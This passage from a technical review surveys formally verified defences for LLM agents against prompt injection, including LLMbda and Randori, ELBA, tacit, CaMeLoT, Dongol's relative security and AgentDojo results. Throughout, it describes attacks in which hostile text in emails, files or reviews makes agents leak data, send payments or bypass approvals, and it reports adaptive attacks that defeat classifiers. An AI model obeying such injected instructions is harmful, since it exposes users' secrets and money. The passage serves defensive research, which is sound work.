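where d₀ and d₁ are the probabilities that the runs don't finish. In the table, both sides equal 0.15. If every run finishes, the right side is zero and the results reveal nothing about the hidden data. The theorem covers only results, so an observer might still learn something from how long a run takes. A program outside LLMbda could also run the same agent repeatedly and add up the leaks, as with CaMeL's retry loop.

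To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running programs, which skips any computation as soon as its label hides it from the observer and substitutes an empty value. Skipping work can't make a run less likely to finish, so this version gives each visible result at least as high a probability as the real one does. It also never uses the hidden data, so its probabilities are the same from x₀ and x₁ and can serve as ω for both. Earlier researchers constructed ω by deleting the secret parts of a program in advance, but that doesn't work when a model writes some of the code during the run.

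### Relaxing trust without releasing secrets

Endorsement breaks part of this guarantee by design, because it lets untrusted data influence trusted results. A second theorem shows that endorsement can't also release secrets.

The theorem splits each label into an integrity part and a confidentiality part, and its observer may see all public data, trusted or not. For this observer, the same statement about μ₀, μ₁ and ω holds for every LLMbda program, including programs that use `endorse`. Even an attacker who chooses all the untrusted inputs can't use an endorsement to extract a secret, because `endorse` changes only the integrity part of a label. If a program endorses an untrusted password, the password becomes trusted but stays secret.

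The Project X request needs a different exception, because the program has to release private text to the manager. The theorem can cover this if the two parts of the label swap roles. It would then guarantee that untrusted text can't influence trusted values such as the recipient, but it would no longer limit which secrets the program releases. If a program could freely make both kinds of exception, the theorem would guarantee nothing.

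### Proving things about the program that makes the calls

Researchers often prove a theorem about a mathematical description of a system, and programmers then write software that is supposed to match it. CaMeL's rules for tracking data have no formal description apart from its Python code. LLMbda's interpreter is written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, and the theorems are about that interpreter. As far as Garby and colleagues know, the interpreter is the first program for running agents with machine-checked security theorems about the program itself.

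The model's replies come over a network, which makes them hard to reason about, so the proofs represent the model as a table with a reply for every possible conversation at every point in a run. With a given table, the interpreter always produces the same result. Another theorem shows that filling in the table at random, using the model's own probabilities, gives the interpreter's results exactly the probabilities used in the noninterference theorem. In a real run, the interpreter looks up an entry by sending a request to the company that hosts the model.

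Several things remain assumed:

- **The replies:** Each one must be an independent draw from probabilities that depend only on the conversation so far. A company that changed its model during a run would break this assumption.
- **The network code:** Lean doesn't check the code that sends the request. Because the proofs treat the request as a table lookup, they also ignore what the hosting company learns from the prompts.
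- **The tools:** The proofs assume that all tools and data are part of the LLMbda program. In the researchers' tests, the "bank" was a record of data that LLMbda functions updated. A real bank or mail server would be outside the proof, which Garby and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.
- **The labels:** A developer has to label each source of data correctly and put the right checks in each tool.

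Users also have to trust Lean itself, including the compiler that turns the interpreter into a working program.

### An agent that rehearses

The theorem's restrictions also affect how an agent can work. Agents that write code usually do so by trial and error. The model writes a program, the agent runs it, and any error message goes back to the model for another attempt.

In LLMbda this loop soon gets stuck. If an attempt reads an untrusted file and then fails, the error message is untrusted and makes the conversation untrusted too. The model's next program then runs as untrusted code, so a payment tool that requires trusted input will reject its calls. CaMeL avoids this by starting each attempt with a clean label, even though the new program depends on earlier errors. It censors the error messages to reduce the risk, but this provides no formal guarantee.

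Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori, after a martial arts term for free sparring, which makes its mistakes on invented data:

1. The model writes a program for the user's request.
2. Randori runs the program in an imitation of the bank account. Reading a file returns placeholder text, and tools that would send money do nothing.
3. If the program fails, the model sees the error and tries again. All the data is invented and trusted, so the conversation stays trusted.
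4. Once a program works, or Randori has used up its retries, the model writes a final version, which runs once on the real account.

Running the final version only once also prevents a retry from sending the same payment twice. But some errors appear only with real data, when it is too late to fix them. The rehearsal doesn't test for label violations either.

The model writes any endorsements in the final program before it has access to real data, which allowed one kind of attack to succeed in the tests. A user asked Randori to make a payment as instructed in a text file whose contents an attacker had replaced. The program endorsed the attacker's instructions, so the payment tool accepted them. Without endorsement, the tool would have refused the payment even if the instructions had been genuine.

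### Checking agent programs with types

LLMbda checks labels while a program runs, but a type system can reject some unsafe programs before they start. A type describes the kind of value a piece of code produces, such as a whole number. In some languages, including Haskell, the type also shows whether the code can have effects, such as writing to a file.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses this to restrict agents that write Haskell. One example is an online calculator whose agent must return a whole number. If someone asks it to delete the server's files and then do a calculation, the model may write a program that does both. But code that deletes files has a different type from a plain whole number, so the type checker rejects the program.

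Types can also control where data comes from. Suppose a developer wants an agent to compile a bibliography using only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The developer defines a "trusted entry" type that the agent's code can obtain only by fetching a record from DBLP. The function that writes the bibliography accepts only this type, so the agent can sort and filter entries but can't add one it made up.

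Zhou and colleagues prove that if a language's type system guarantees some property of every program it accepts, the property also holds for programs that call agents, provided the system checks all the code that agents generate. The proof replaces each call to an agent with an ordinary function that queries the model, checks the type of its reply and runs the code. The result is an ordinary program that passes the type checker, so the language's existing guarantee applies, although the theorem doesn't strengthen it.

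Their system is called ELBA, although Garby and colleagues call it TypeGuard. It tracks information flow with LIO, an existing Haskell library that checks labels at run time. Unlike CaMeL, ELBA lets an agent read data and then write more code in response. After the agent reads an untrusted source, its privileges drop to the level of that source, much as David C recommends.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system called tacit for the language Scala. It uses capabilities, the remedy Hardy proposed for confused deputies. Each function's type lists the capabilities the function can use, such as access to a file. Tacit puts private text in a wrapper, and the agent can process the text only with functions that have no capabilities. The agent could convert the text to capital letters, for example, but the compiler would reject code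 that also wrote it to a file. The result stays in the wrapper. If the agent prints it, the model receives only asterisks, while the user sees the real text on a separate channel.

Tacit treats the cloud-hosted model that runs the agent as a possible attacker, so it allows private text to go only to a second, trusted model. For Project X, the second model would write the summary, and the developer would have to provide a tool that could deliver the wrapped text only to the manager. Odersky and colleagues exclude leaks through timing from tacit's guarantee, which also doesn't cover other programs that the agent starts. Users must also trust the Scala compiler and tacit's library. Garby and colleagues point out that neither tacit nor ELBA has a machine-checked theorem about the complete agent.

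### Checking a sequence of actions

Some rules concern the order of an agent's actions. *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system for enforcing them, from the company Invariant Labs and ETH Zurich. The system keeps a list of everything an agent has done and checks it against a developer's rules before each tool call.

One of their rules stops an agent from sending a Slack message with link previews after it has read a Google document. The researchers found that hostile text in a spreadsheet could make an agent include a link containing private data in a Slack message. Slack opened the link to create a preview, which sent the data to the attacker. They confirmed the flaw in two widely used systems, and the makers fixed it.

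If the analyser works correctly, it blocks every action that breaks a rule, however the attacker words the hostile text. This guarantee is much weaker than noninterference. To decide whether information could flow from a document to a message, the analyser checks only whether the agent read the document first. Some rules also use classifiers to recognise personal data, and classifiers make mistakes.

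The rule itself may also be wrong. One rule in the paper is meant to stop an agent that has read personal data from emailing anyone except a document's owner. As printed, its final condition is reversed, so it blocks emails to the owner and allows emails to everyone else.

CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues published in September 2026, checks the actions an agent could take in the future. In their example of the message to Bob, whose address comes from a chat channel, a developer can require a trusted recipient with this rule:

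AG (call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

AG means "at every point on every path", and the arrow means "only if". CaMeLoT checks the rule as follows:

1. It turns the plan into five states: the start, one state for each of the three calls (reading the channel, finding the address and sending the message), and the end.
2. It records where each value came from. Bob's address came from the quarantined model, so CaMeLoT marks it as tainted.
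3. A model checker examines every state. In the fourth, the plan calls the messaging tool with a tainted recipient, so the rule fails.
4. The plan goes back to the planning model for repair. The new plan might use an address that the user had supplied.

A runtime monitor could also have blocked that message when the agent tried to send it. Other rules can't be enforced that way. For example, a security team may require its agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it creates:

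AG (call_create_incident_ticket ⇒ AF (call_resolve_incident ∨ call_escalate_to_ir_team))

AF means "eventually, on every path", and ∨ means "or". An agent breaks this rule by omitting a required action, so a monitor that inspects one call at a time has no offending call to block. CaMeLoT can reject the plan because it examines the whole plan in advance.

CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request. A language model chooses from ten kinds of requirement, such as "b is allowed only after a", and ordinary code turns its choices into formulas. This prevents badly formed rules but not mistaken ones. The model identified exactly the right set of required actions for 85 of 97 test tasks.

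Nikolaou and colleagues don't prove that their translation of a plan into states always preserves the plan's behaviour. CaMeLoT also leaves most confidentiality checks to CaMeL's interpreter, because the list of people who may read a file is often unknown until the plan runs. CaMeLoT doesn't change that interpreter, so a plan can pass every check in advance and still leak a secret through a branch that doesn't run.

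## What can be proved about an agent that is meant to disclose some data?

Some agents must give private data to outsiders as part of their job, so nobody can prove that they reveal nothing. It can still be possible to prove that hostile text cannot make an agent reveal more than outsiders could already learn through its ordinary task. Dongol calls this property relative security and uses a computer to prove that a simple monitor can provide it for any plan. However, the basic definition is weaker than it sounds, and it applies only to agents that plan before they read untrusted text.

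### Why noninterference rejects a calendar assistant

Suppose that when anyone asks for a meeting, Alice's assistant replies with the times she is free. A stranger sends the same request in two runs, but Alice is free on Tuesday in one and on Thursday in the other. The replies differ, so what the stranger sees depends on Alice's private calendar, which violates noninterference even if nobody attacks the assistant.

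A developer could declassify the calendar, but would have to write a release policy like this for every task. Treating an agent as insecure whenever its model obeys an injected instruction is also too strict. If the model obeys an instruction in the stranger's email to send Alice's free times, the stranger learns only what an ordinary request would have revealed.

Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and runtime monitor, but whose model reads untrusted text as data and never obeys it. The real agent is relatively secure if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent. Nobody has to write a release policy, because the limit is whatever the task discloses when carried out without injections.

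### An idea from processor design

Memory is much slower than a processor, so modern processors predict which branch a program will take and start running it while they wait for data. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of recently used data. Spectre attacks, which became public in 2018, recover secrets from those traces.

Many programs reveal some data even on a processor that never guesses. *Relative Security* (Dongol, Griffin and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying the leaks that guessing adds by comparing a program's leaks with and without it.

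An extended version, *Relative Security* (Derrick, Dongol and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a function that takes a number and uses the first item in a list if the number is below a limit N. Using the item leaves a trace of it in the cache. If the processor wrongly guesses that the number will pass the check, it can use the item even when the number is too high. If N is 2, this reveals nothing new, because an attacker could call the function with the number 1 and get the same trace. If N is 0, no number passes the check, so the item leaks only because of the wrong guess.

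*FSLH* (2025) uses the same property to prove that a method of hardening programs against Spectre works. When the property is applied to agents, obeying an injection takes the place of the processor's guessing.

### A leak takes two runs

Showing that an attacker learned a secret requires comparing more than one run. Dongol, Griffin and colleagues illustrate this with a program that adds a secret number to the attacker's input and prints the sum. If the input is 0, the program prints 5 when the secret is 5, and 4 when the secret is 4. The attacker's input is the same in both runs but the output differs, so the attacker can tell the two secrets apart.

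For an agent, three lists describe a run r:

- Sec(r) contains the private values that the plan reads from trusted sources, such as Alice's calendar.
- Act(r) contains the attacker's actions, which are the untrusted texts that the monitor lets the agent read.
- Obs(r) contains what the attacker observes, which is the allowed calls to tools the attacker can see, with their arguments.

Two runs r₁ and r₂ leak the pair of secrets (σ₁, σ₂) if

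Sec(r₁) = σ₁, Sec(r₂) = σ₂, Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

The first two conditions say which secrets the runs contain. The third says that the attacker supplied the same texts in both, and the fourth says that the attacker saw different things. Writing this as leak(r₁, r₂, σ₁, σ₂), the agent is relatively secure if, for all its runs r₁ and r₂ and all σ₁ and σ₂,

leak(r₁, r₂, σ₁, σ₂) ⇒ there are reference runs v₁ and v₂ with leak(v₁, v₂, σ₁, σ₂)

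Each reference run must start with the same memory and trusted inputs as the run it matches. The attacker's texts must be the same in v₁ and v₂, but they can differ from those in r₁ and r₂.

The calendar assistant passes because of this freedom. Let r₁ and r₂ be runs in which the model obeys the injected instruction, with Alice free on Tuesday in r₁ and on Thursday in r₂. Let v₁ and v₂ be the corresponding runs of the reference agent, with a genuine meeting request in place of the injection. The reference agent replies "Tuesday" in v₁ and "Thursday" in v₂, so it leaks the same information.

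### Small agents that test the definition

Without a monitor, Dongol's email summariser can leak its user's account number in a web address. Two runs with different account numbers then request different addresses. The reference agent never fetches a page for this task, so it has no matching leak. A fence is a rule that withdraws tools when the agent reads untrusted text. With a fence in place, the attacker sees nothing in either run, so there is no leak for the reference agent to match.

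In another example, the calendar assistant also holds a private reset code left over from a different task, and an attacker uses an injection to make it include the code in its reply. No email would make the reference agent send the code, so the assistant is not relatively secure. As when it sent the calendar, the model follows the attacker's instruction, but this time the attacker learns something an honest request could not have revealed.

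The fence also has to come early enough. Dongol compares three agents whose plans withdraw the sending tool themselves:

| When the plan withdraws the tool | What an injection can send first |
|---|---|
| After reading the email and then a secret | The secret |
| After reading the email but before the secret | Anything private already in memory |
| Before reading the email | Nothing |

In processors, a late fence can be enough, and Derrick and colleagues recommend placing fences as late as possible so that the processor can run ahead for longer. The leaking instruction is already part of the program, so a programmer can put the fence just before it. But an injection adds its own call, which can come at any point after the model reads the email.

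### Approving a tool or approving a message

Many products ask the user for approval before an agent acts. Dongol shows that the protection this gives depends on what the approval covers. In Dongol's example, an agent repeatedly reads an email, waits for Alice to approve a reply and sends the reply. Its memory also contains private data that the plan never sends.

In one version, Alice's approval allows the next email, whatever it contains. After she approves the reply but before the plan sends it, an injection can email the private data to the attacker. This uses up the approval, so the monitor then blocks the reply Alice wanted.

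In the other version, the approval allows only the exact message Alice saw, so the monitor denies any injected email that differs from it. Dongol proves that every approved reply is sent and nothing else is, for all injections that try to send email, provided that the model doesn't keep obeying them forever. If the private data is identical to the approved reply, the injected call succeeds and the message leaves one step early. An attacker who can measure timing therefore learns that the two are the same.

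The proof treats Alice's approval as trusted, so it doesn't protect her if she approves a message without reading it.

A limit on the number of emails has a similar weakness. If an agent may send one email per run, an injection can make it send a different email before the planned one. The limit works if the agent sends the planned email before it reads any untrusted text.

### The fence theorem

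Dongol's fence theorem covers every plan that can be written in the paper's small agent language. It guarantees relative security under these conditions:

- When the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection can call.
- No later trusted input, such as an approval, gives any of those tools back.
- Each instruction the model obeys produces a single tool call, and the agent does not store the result.
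- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. The secrets can affect what it tries to send, but neither they nor the monitor's responses can affect when it obeys.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's visible calls, but not their timing or which requests the monitor refused.
- The run ends. If it could go on forever, the model must not be able to keep obeying injections forever.

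The theorem also makes assumptions about deployment, for example that every tool call passes through the monitor. Under its assumptions, the theorem holds even if the attacker chooses which texts the model obeys and has the model compute a call's arguments from everything in the agent's memory.

We can see why the theorem holds by running the real agent and the reference agent side by side on the same inputs. They take the same steps until the real agent makes an injected call. It can do this only after reading untrusted text, and by then the monitor has withdrawn the tool. The monitor therefore denies the call, and its own state stays the same. The reference agent waits for one step, and then both continue with the plan.

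Every run of the real agent therefore has a matching reference run with the same secrets, attacker texts and observations. If two real runs leak something, the two matching reference runs leak it too. The delay doesn't matter because this attacker can't see timing.

The plan can still disclose data. For example, if injections can call only the web-fetching tool, the plan can email Alice's calendar to a stranger after reading the stranger's request. The theorem therefore covers some agents that violate noninterference.

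### What happens when a condition fails

An agent that works in a loop may need withdrawn tools restored. Suppose that each day it regains its sending tool when it reads a private report, then loses the tool when it reads an email. On the second day, it regains the tool while the first day's email is still in its context, so an instruction in that email can make it send out the new report. To prevent this, tools should be restored only at the start of a fresh session with an empty context. As under the Rule of Two, loading long-term memory must count as reading untrusted text.

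The single-call condition matters because an injection might alter stored data without calling a tool. Suppose the plan reads a secret and an email, then sends the email back to its author. A fence can't withdraw the sending tool, because the plan needs it. If an attacker wrote the email, an injected program could overwrite the stored email with the secret, and the plan would send the secret to the attacker. A sandbox that discards the program's changes prevents this. The fence must also block reads by the injected program, because requesting a page from an attacker's server can leak data.

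The theorem also assumes that, apart from making the injected calls, the model does its assigned work honestly, so it doesn't cover a quarantined model that quotes private notes in a planned reply. Dongol confirms that a two-model agent without labels leaks this way. Labels prevent the leak, but in Dongol's example they also block the honest reply.

The Project X assistant can't do its job if a fence withdraws the whole email tool. In a model of another attack, Dongol treats sending to each recipient as a separate tool and withdraws all of them except the one the user needs. The Project X monitor could likewise leave only the tool for emailing the manager, so the outsider would receive nothing. The fence theorem would cover injected instructions to email anyone else, but not injected instructions to email the manager.

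### How much the plan itself reveals

Relative security limits what an injection adds, but the plan may already reveal too much. Dongol provides a way to check this on the reference agent alone. Let δ be a function that keeps only the part of the secrets that the developer is willing to disclose. If the secrets are a calendar and a reset code, δ could keep the calendar and drop the code. The reference agent discloses at most δ if, for all its runs v₁ and v₂,

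Act(v₁) = Act(v₂) and δ(Sec(v₁)) = δ(Sec(v₂)) ⇒ Obs(v₁) = Obs(v₂)

In this example, changing only the reset code must not change anything the attacker sees. If the reference agent meets this limit and the real agent is secure relative to it, the real agent meets the limit too. If the real agent broke the limit, it would leak a difference between two sets of secrets with the same calendar. The reference agent would then have to leak that difference as well, which the limit rules out.

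The summariser's plan makes no outside calls, so δ can drop everything. With the fence, the summariser satisfies noninterference for an attacker who can't see timing or refusals.

### Twenty-five verdicts

Dongol proves or refutes relative security for 25 small agents. Ten are secure and nine leak. Whether the other six are secure depends on what the attacker can see, whether the agent has a sandbox, or how the model behaves. For example, spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, is secure if the model never obeys marked text, but otherwise every way of marking the text fails against some possible model.

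The proofs take up about 31,600 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a proof checker comparable to Lean. Dongol produced them with help from Claude Code, and Isabelle checked them all. They concern a mathematical model of an agent, whereas the LLMbda proofs concern a program that queries a real language model.

Many of the "secure" verdicts cover only the injection in the example. The calendar assistant, for instance, is secure against an instruction to send the calendar but may not be secure against others. The negative verdicts are easier to use because each includes two secrets, one hostile text and the difference that an attacker would see, which a developer can turn into a test.

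### Secure for the wrong reasons

A monitor that refuses every call makes any agent secure relative to the reference agent. The reference agent has the same monitor and is equally useless, so comparing the two doesn't show that the agent can't do its job. Dongol therefore says that developers must check separately whether the agent completes its tasks.

Withdrawing a tool can even make a secure agent insecure. Suppose the plan emails a report to an outsider, and an injection sends the outsider the same report in a web address. The agent is relatively secure because the outsider was going to get the report anyway. If the monitor withdraws only the email tool, the reference agent no longer sends the report, so the injection now causes a leak.

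A more serious problem is that the definition compares only two secrets at a time. Suppose the reference agent accepts one guess at a four-digit PIN per run and replies "right" or "wrong", but an injection makes the real agent send the PIN itself. The injection reveals which of 10,000 possible PINs is correct, while honest use would reveal only whether one guess is right.

The real agent still meets the definition of relative security. To match a leak between the PINs 1234 and 5678, the reference runs can both use the guess 1234, which gives "right" for one PIN and "wrong" for the other. Each pair of PINs has a guess that works, but the definition lets that guess depend on the secrets, which a real attacker doesn't know.

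The limit δ doesn't help, because some guess can distinguish any two PINs, so δ has to allow disclosure of the whole PIN.

Dongol's stricter version, uniform relative security, fixes this. It requires a function α, chosen before the runs and secrets, that converts the attacker's texts into texts for the reference agent:

Act(v₁) = α(Act(r₁)) and Act(v₂) = α(Act(r₂))

α must now map the injected text to a single guess, such as 0000. The reference agent answers "wrong" to that guess for both 1234 and 5678, so it can't match the leak, and the agent fails the test. Agents covered by the fence theorem pass this stricter test because the proof uses the same attacker texts for both agents.

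*Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, Dongol's follow-up paper, describes a more realistic case of the same problem. A support agent uses a model to check whether a customer's email contains the right credential, and sends the customer's order details if the model's answer is yes. An attacker can obtain every customer's details with an email falsely stating that the model has already verified the sender. The agent still counts as relatively secure, because the reference agent also answers differently when an email contains the right credential.

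This kind of attack has worked in Tensor Trust, an online game where players wrote prompts to protect accounts with access codes. One 18-character input opened 43 accounts with 36 different codes. The paper selected the 43 accounts from 77 suitable ones on which players had tried that input, so they are not a random sample. The accounts held no private data, so the paper put an invented secret behind each and replayed the recorded answers, and the replay passed the test for relative security.

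The paper proposes relative robustness, which requires the reference agent to reproduce each leak together with the actions that accompany it. The support agent has this property only if the model never accepts the same email for two different valid credentials. Comparing the credentials in ordinary code guarantees this.

The attacker model can also hide a leak. The version that ignores timing compares only runs in which the attacker sees the same number of calls between reads. Suppose an injection fetches a permitted page if a secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise, and the plan then sends a fixed message. The attacker sees two calls if the secret is 0 and one otherwise, which reveals whether it is 0, but the definition misses this leak because it never compares those runs. The fence theorem avoids this problem too, because its proof matches each run to a reference run with the same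 visible calls.

### What the definition leaves out

Relative security covers only leaks, so an agent can have it and still pay an attacker's bill. The follow-up paper addresses this with relative integrity. An agent has this property if, for the same trusted inputs, the reference agent could also carry out every sequence of actions that an attacker can cause.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If an injected instruction makes the agent pay Mallory an extra £1,000, the agent violates relative integrity, because the reference agent never makes two payments. If the instruction makes it pay Mallory instead of Bob, it doesn't violate relative integrity, because an ordinary invoice that named Mallory would have the same effect. To prevent that, the plan or the monitor would have to check the payee.

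An agent can have relative security without relative integrity, or the reverse. EchoLeak put private data in an image address of a kind that Copilot already produced, so the attack violates relative security but not relative integrity. If an assistant replies to every email with its user's calendar and an injection makes it reply twice, only relative integrity is violated, because the second reply reveals nothing new but the reference agent would never send it. The fence theorem extends to relative integrity and relative robustness, so an early fence also prevents unwanted actions like the second reply.

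Dongol does not cover multi-agent systems, tools whose replies depend on what the agent sends them, or side channels other than the simple timing described above. The restriction on tools excludes a search engine run by the attacker, who could read a query containing private data and then choose the reply.

The definition also excludes agents whose model chooses every step. The plain email assistant decides what to do next after reading each message, so it has no plan fixed before it reads untrusted text. Without such a plan, there is no reference agent to compare it with, and the definition can't classify it as secure or insecure.

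## How much useful work do the guarantees cost?

Agents complete far fewer tasks when strict security policies are on. In one set of banking tests, CaMeL succeeded in two-thirds of its runs with its policy checks off and in just over a third with them on. Randori, the agent that runs on LLMbda's machine-checked interpreter, succeeded in three-quarters with its checks always on, partly because its programs can make exceptions to the rules. An agent can also complete some of the blocked tasks by asking its user for approval, but users tire of being asked.

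### How AgentDojo keeps score

Most of these results come from AgentDojo. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated settings, called suites, and filled them with invented emails, files, messages and transactions:

| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 |
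| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 |

A user task might be to pay the bill in a certain file, and an attacker's goal might be to send money to the attacker's account. The benchmark plants the attack in data that the agent will read during the task. It pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same suite, which gives 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 attack cases. A later version adds goals to the workspace suite, which brings the total to 949.

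Ordinary code scores each run by checking the agent's answer and comparing the simulated accounts before and after. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because a successful injection might fool it too. They report three figures: the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes correctly under attack, and the share of attacks that achieve their goal.

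Fixed checks sometimes misjudge whether an attack succeeded. In one test of tacit, the system for agents that write Scala, a user asked the agent to book a hotel. An attacker had planted a recommendation for a second hotel in the first one's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel and quoted the reviews to the user. AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack because the second hotel's name appeared in the answer. Odersky and colleagues report no other successful attack on tacit in any of AgentDojo's four suites.

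### Results with policies on and off

The table shows the share of user tasks completed. Except for tacit, the figures are for runs without attacks.

| System | Tested by | Model | Suite | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | Garby and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Banking | – | 36 of 48 runs (75%) |
| CaMeL | Garby and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Banking | 32 of 48 runs (67%) | 18 of 48 runs (38%) |
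| ELBA | Zhou and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | Slack | 16 of 21 (76%) | 9 of 21 (43%) |
| CaMeL | Zhou and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | Slack | 16 of 21 (76%) | 6 of 21 (29%) |
| ELBA | Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Slack | 16 of 21 (76%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| CaMeL | Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Slack | 17 of 21 (81%) | 5 of 21 (24%) |
| SPA | Girrens and Wang | GPT-5.4-nano | All four | 52.6% | 27.8% |
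| FIDES | Costa and colleagues | GPT-4o | Banking | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| FIDES | Costa and colleagues | GPT-4o | Slack | 63.8% | 47.6% |
| tacit | Odersky and colleagues | o4-mini | Banking | – | 59.0%, under attack |
| tacit | Odersky and colleagues | o4-mini | Slack | – | 47.6%, under attack |

Only rows from the same paper, suite and model are safe to compare. "Policies on" means something different for each system, since each team wrote its own rules. The FIDES results date from 2025 and use a much older model. Garby and colleagues cite an earlier result for ELBA, then called TypeGuard, in which turning the policies on cut completed Slack tasks from 15 to 8.

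Garby and colleagues' test doesn't show whether Randori or CaMeL without policies completes more tasks. The 48 runs cover only 16 different banking tasks, each run three times, and the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 75% ± 18.9 points for Randori and 66.7% ± 23.4 points for CaMeL without policies. The gap between Randori and CaMeL with policies is larger and more convincing. It also appeared on a second model, MiMo-v2.5, where Randori completed 31 of 48 runs and CaMeL with policies completed 18.

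However, Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and its planning model can write endorsements, which relabel untrusted data as trusted. When Garby and colleagues removed that ability, Randori's score fell from 36 to 30 on a third model, Qwen3.7-plus, and from 31 to 26 on MiMo. Both lower scores are well above CaMeL's 18, so endorsements explain only part of the difference.

### Two reasons for lost tasks

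Some tasks fail because the agent finds it hard to work with data it can't see. Others fail because the policy forbids an action the task needs. The FIDES tests separate the two. These are averages over the four suites with GPT-4o:

| Agent | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 84% | 42% |
| FIDES | 61% | 50% |

Hiding untrusted data from the planning model reduced task completion by 23 percentage points before FIDES enforced any policy. The model confused variable names, for example, or made calls it didn't need. Enforcing the policies lowered completion by another 11 points. The policies lowered it by 42 points for the ordinary agent, which had nothing hidden from it, because that agent soon read something untrusted and could no longer use its tools.

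Better models reduce the loss of useful work that occurs even without security policies. In the travel suite with policies on, FIDES completed 41% of tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a later OpenAI model. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise found that multi-CaMeL, their version of CaMeL for groups of agents, lost less useful work with more capable models, and only a modest amount with the strongest. They ran it without security policies, so their result doesn't include work lost to policies.

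Security policies still block useful work, even with better models. With Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, CaMeL could plan most of the Slack tasks, but its policies blocked more than half of those it could otherwise complete. In SPA's tests, the label check rejected the plan in about 53% of runs, usually because the plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted input.

Some of those rejections are correct. If a user asks an agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, an agent that enforces a policy against acting on untrusted text has to refuse. AgentDojo counts the refusal as a failure, because the file is genuine in the run without an attack. An agent that enforces this policy and never asks for approval therefore can't score 100%, however capable its model is.

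The programming style itself seems to have little effect on performance. Odersky and colleagues compared agents that wrote Scala under tacit's restrictions with agents that made ordinary tool calls. On simulated customer service tasks, the Scala agents scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with all three models tested. On a benchmark of real software bugs, they solved 41.7%, compared with 43.3% for the ordinary agents.

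### Most of the attacks never test the labels

Randori resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs, which covered 16 tasks and nine attacks, each repeated three times on each of its three models. The labels account for only some of that resistance.

Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 task-attack pairs into two groups. The first group has 97 pairs, in which the attack needs a tool call or a file that the plan for the user's task would never contain. For example, a plan for summarizing recent transactions has no step that sends money, and hostile text can't add one. These attacks should fail even with the label checks switched off.

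In the other 47 pairs, the plan contains the kind of action the attacker needs, such as a payment, so the attack only has to change the details. The flow rules matter for these pairs. Both successful attacks on Randori were in this group, in two runs of the same pair with GPT-5.2.

Which group an attack belongs to depends on the program the planning model writes. Without policies, an attack from the supposedly harmless group succeeded twice against CaMeL. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly, and the planning model wrote a program that could run whichever tool the file named.

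The type of agent also matters. ELBA and tacit let an agent read data and then write more code, so an attacker can try to add any action. Garby and colleagues point out that every attack on these two systems therefore tests the policies.

### What a perfect score can establish

With two of its models, Randori resisted every attack in the group of 47. If a system resists all n attacks in a sample, the 95% confidence interval that Garby and colleagues use runs from

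n / (n + 3.84)

up to 100%, where 3.84 is 1.96², the square of the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. For 47 pairs the lower end is 47 / 50.84, or 92.4%. A perfect score is therefore compatible with about one in thirteen attacks of this kind succeeding. For the 97 easier pairs, the lower end is 96.2%.

Repeating each of the 47 pairs three times gives 141 runs, but the calculation still uses 47 because a second run of the same attack reveals little about different attacks. Raising the lower end of the interval to 99% would take about 380 different pairs with no failures. Like any measured rate, the interval applies only to attacks like those in the sample.

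Randori also has a proof, so its security doesn't depend on this test alone. The test is mainly useful for checking the proof's assumptions, such as the labels on each data source.

### Harder tests

AgentDojo's fixed attacks are now too weak to separate good defences from bad ones. In the main Slack tests by Zhou and colleagues, four models (Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4) resisted all 105 attacks in each setting, even with no policies.

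Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated an attack that always takes over the model reading the hostile text. Whenever one of ELBA's subagents received text containing the attack's marker, they replaced its whole prompt with that text, so that it had only the attacker's instructions to follow. They ran each of the 105 pairs seven times:

| Model | Attacks resisted, no policies | Attacks resisted, policies on | Tasks completed, no policies | Tasks completed, policies on |
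|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8% | 100% | 71.2% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.6% | 100% | 75.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.5% | 100% | 75.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5% | 100% | 67.2% | 40.0% |

This is a better test of a system-level defence than another collection of attack texts, because the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is. AgentDojo counted 29 of the runs as successful attacks. Zhou and colleagues checked each one and found that the agent had only opened a fixed web address, which leaked nothing.

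In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted the attacks to each defence. They tested ten defences on five models, telling the attacker only whether each attempt had worked. PIGuard, a classifier, blocked all the fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adapted ones succeeded. Five defences had almost completely stopped the fixed attacks on that agent, but only Progent, which restricts tool calls using rules outside the model, remained effective against the adapted ones. Most of the ten defences either prevented a lot of useful work or were insecure.

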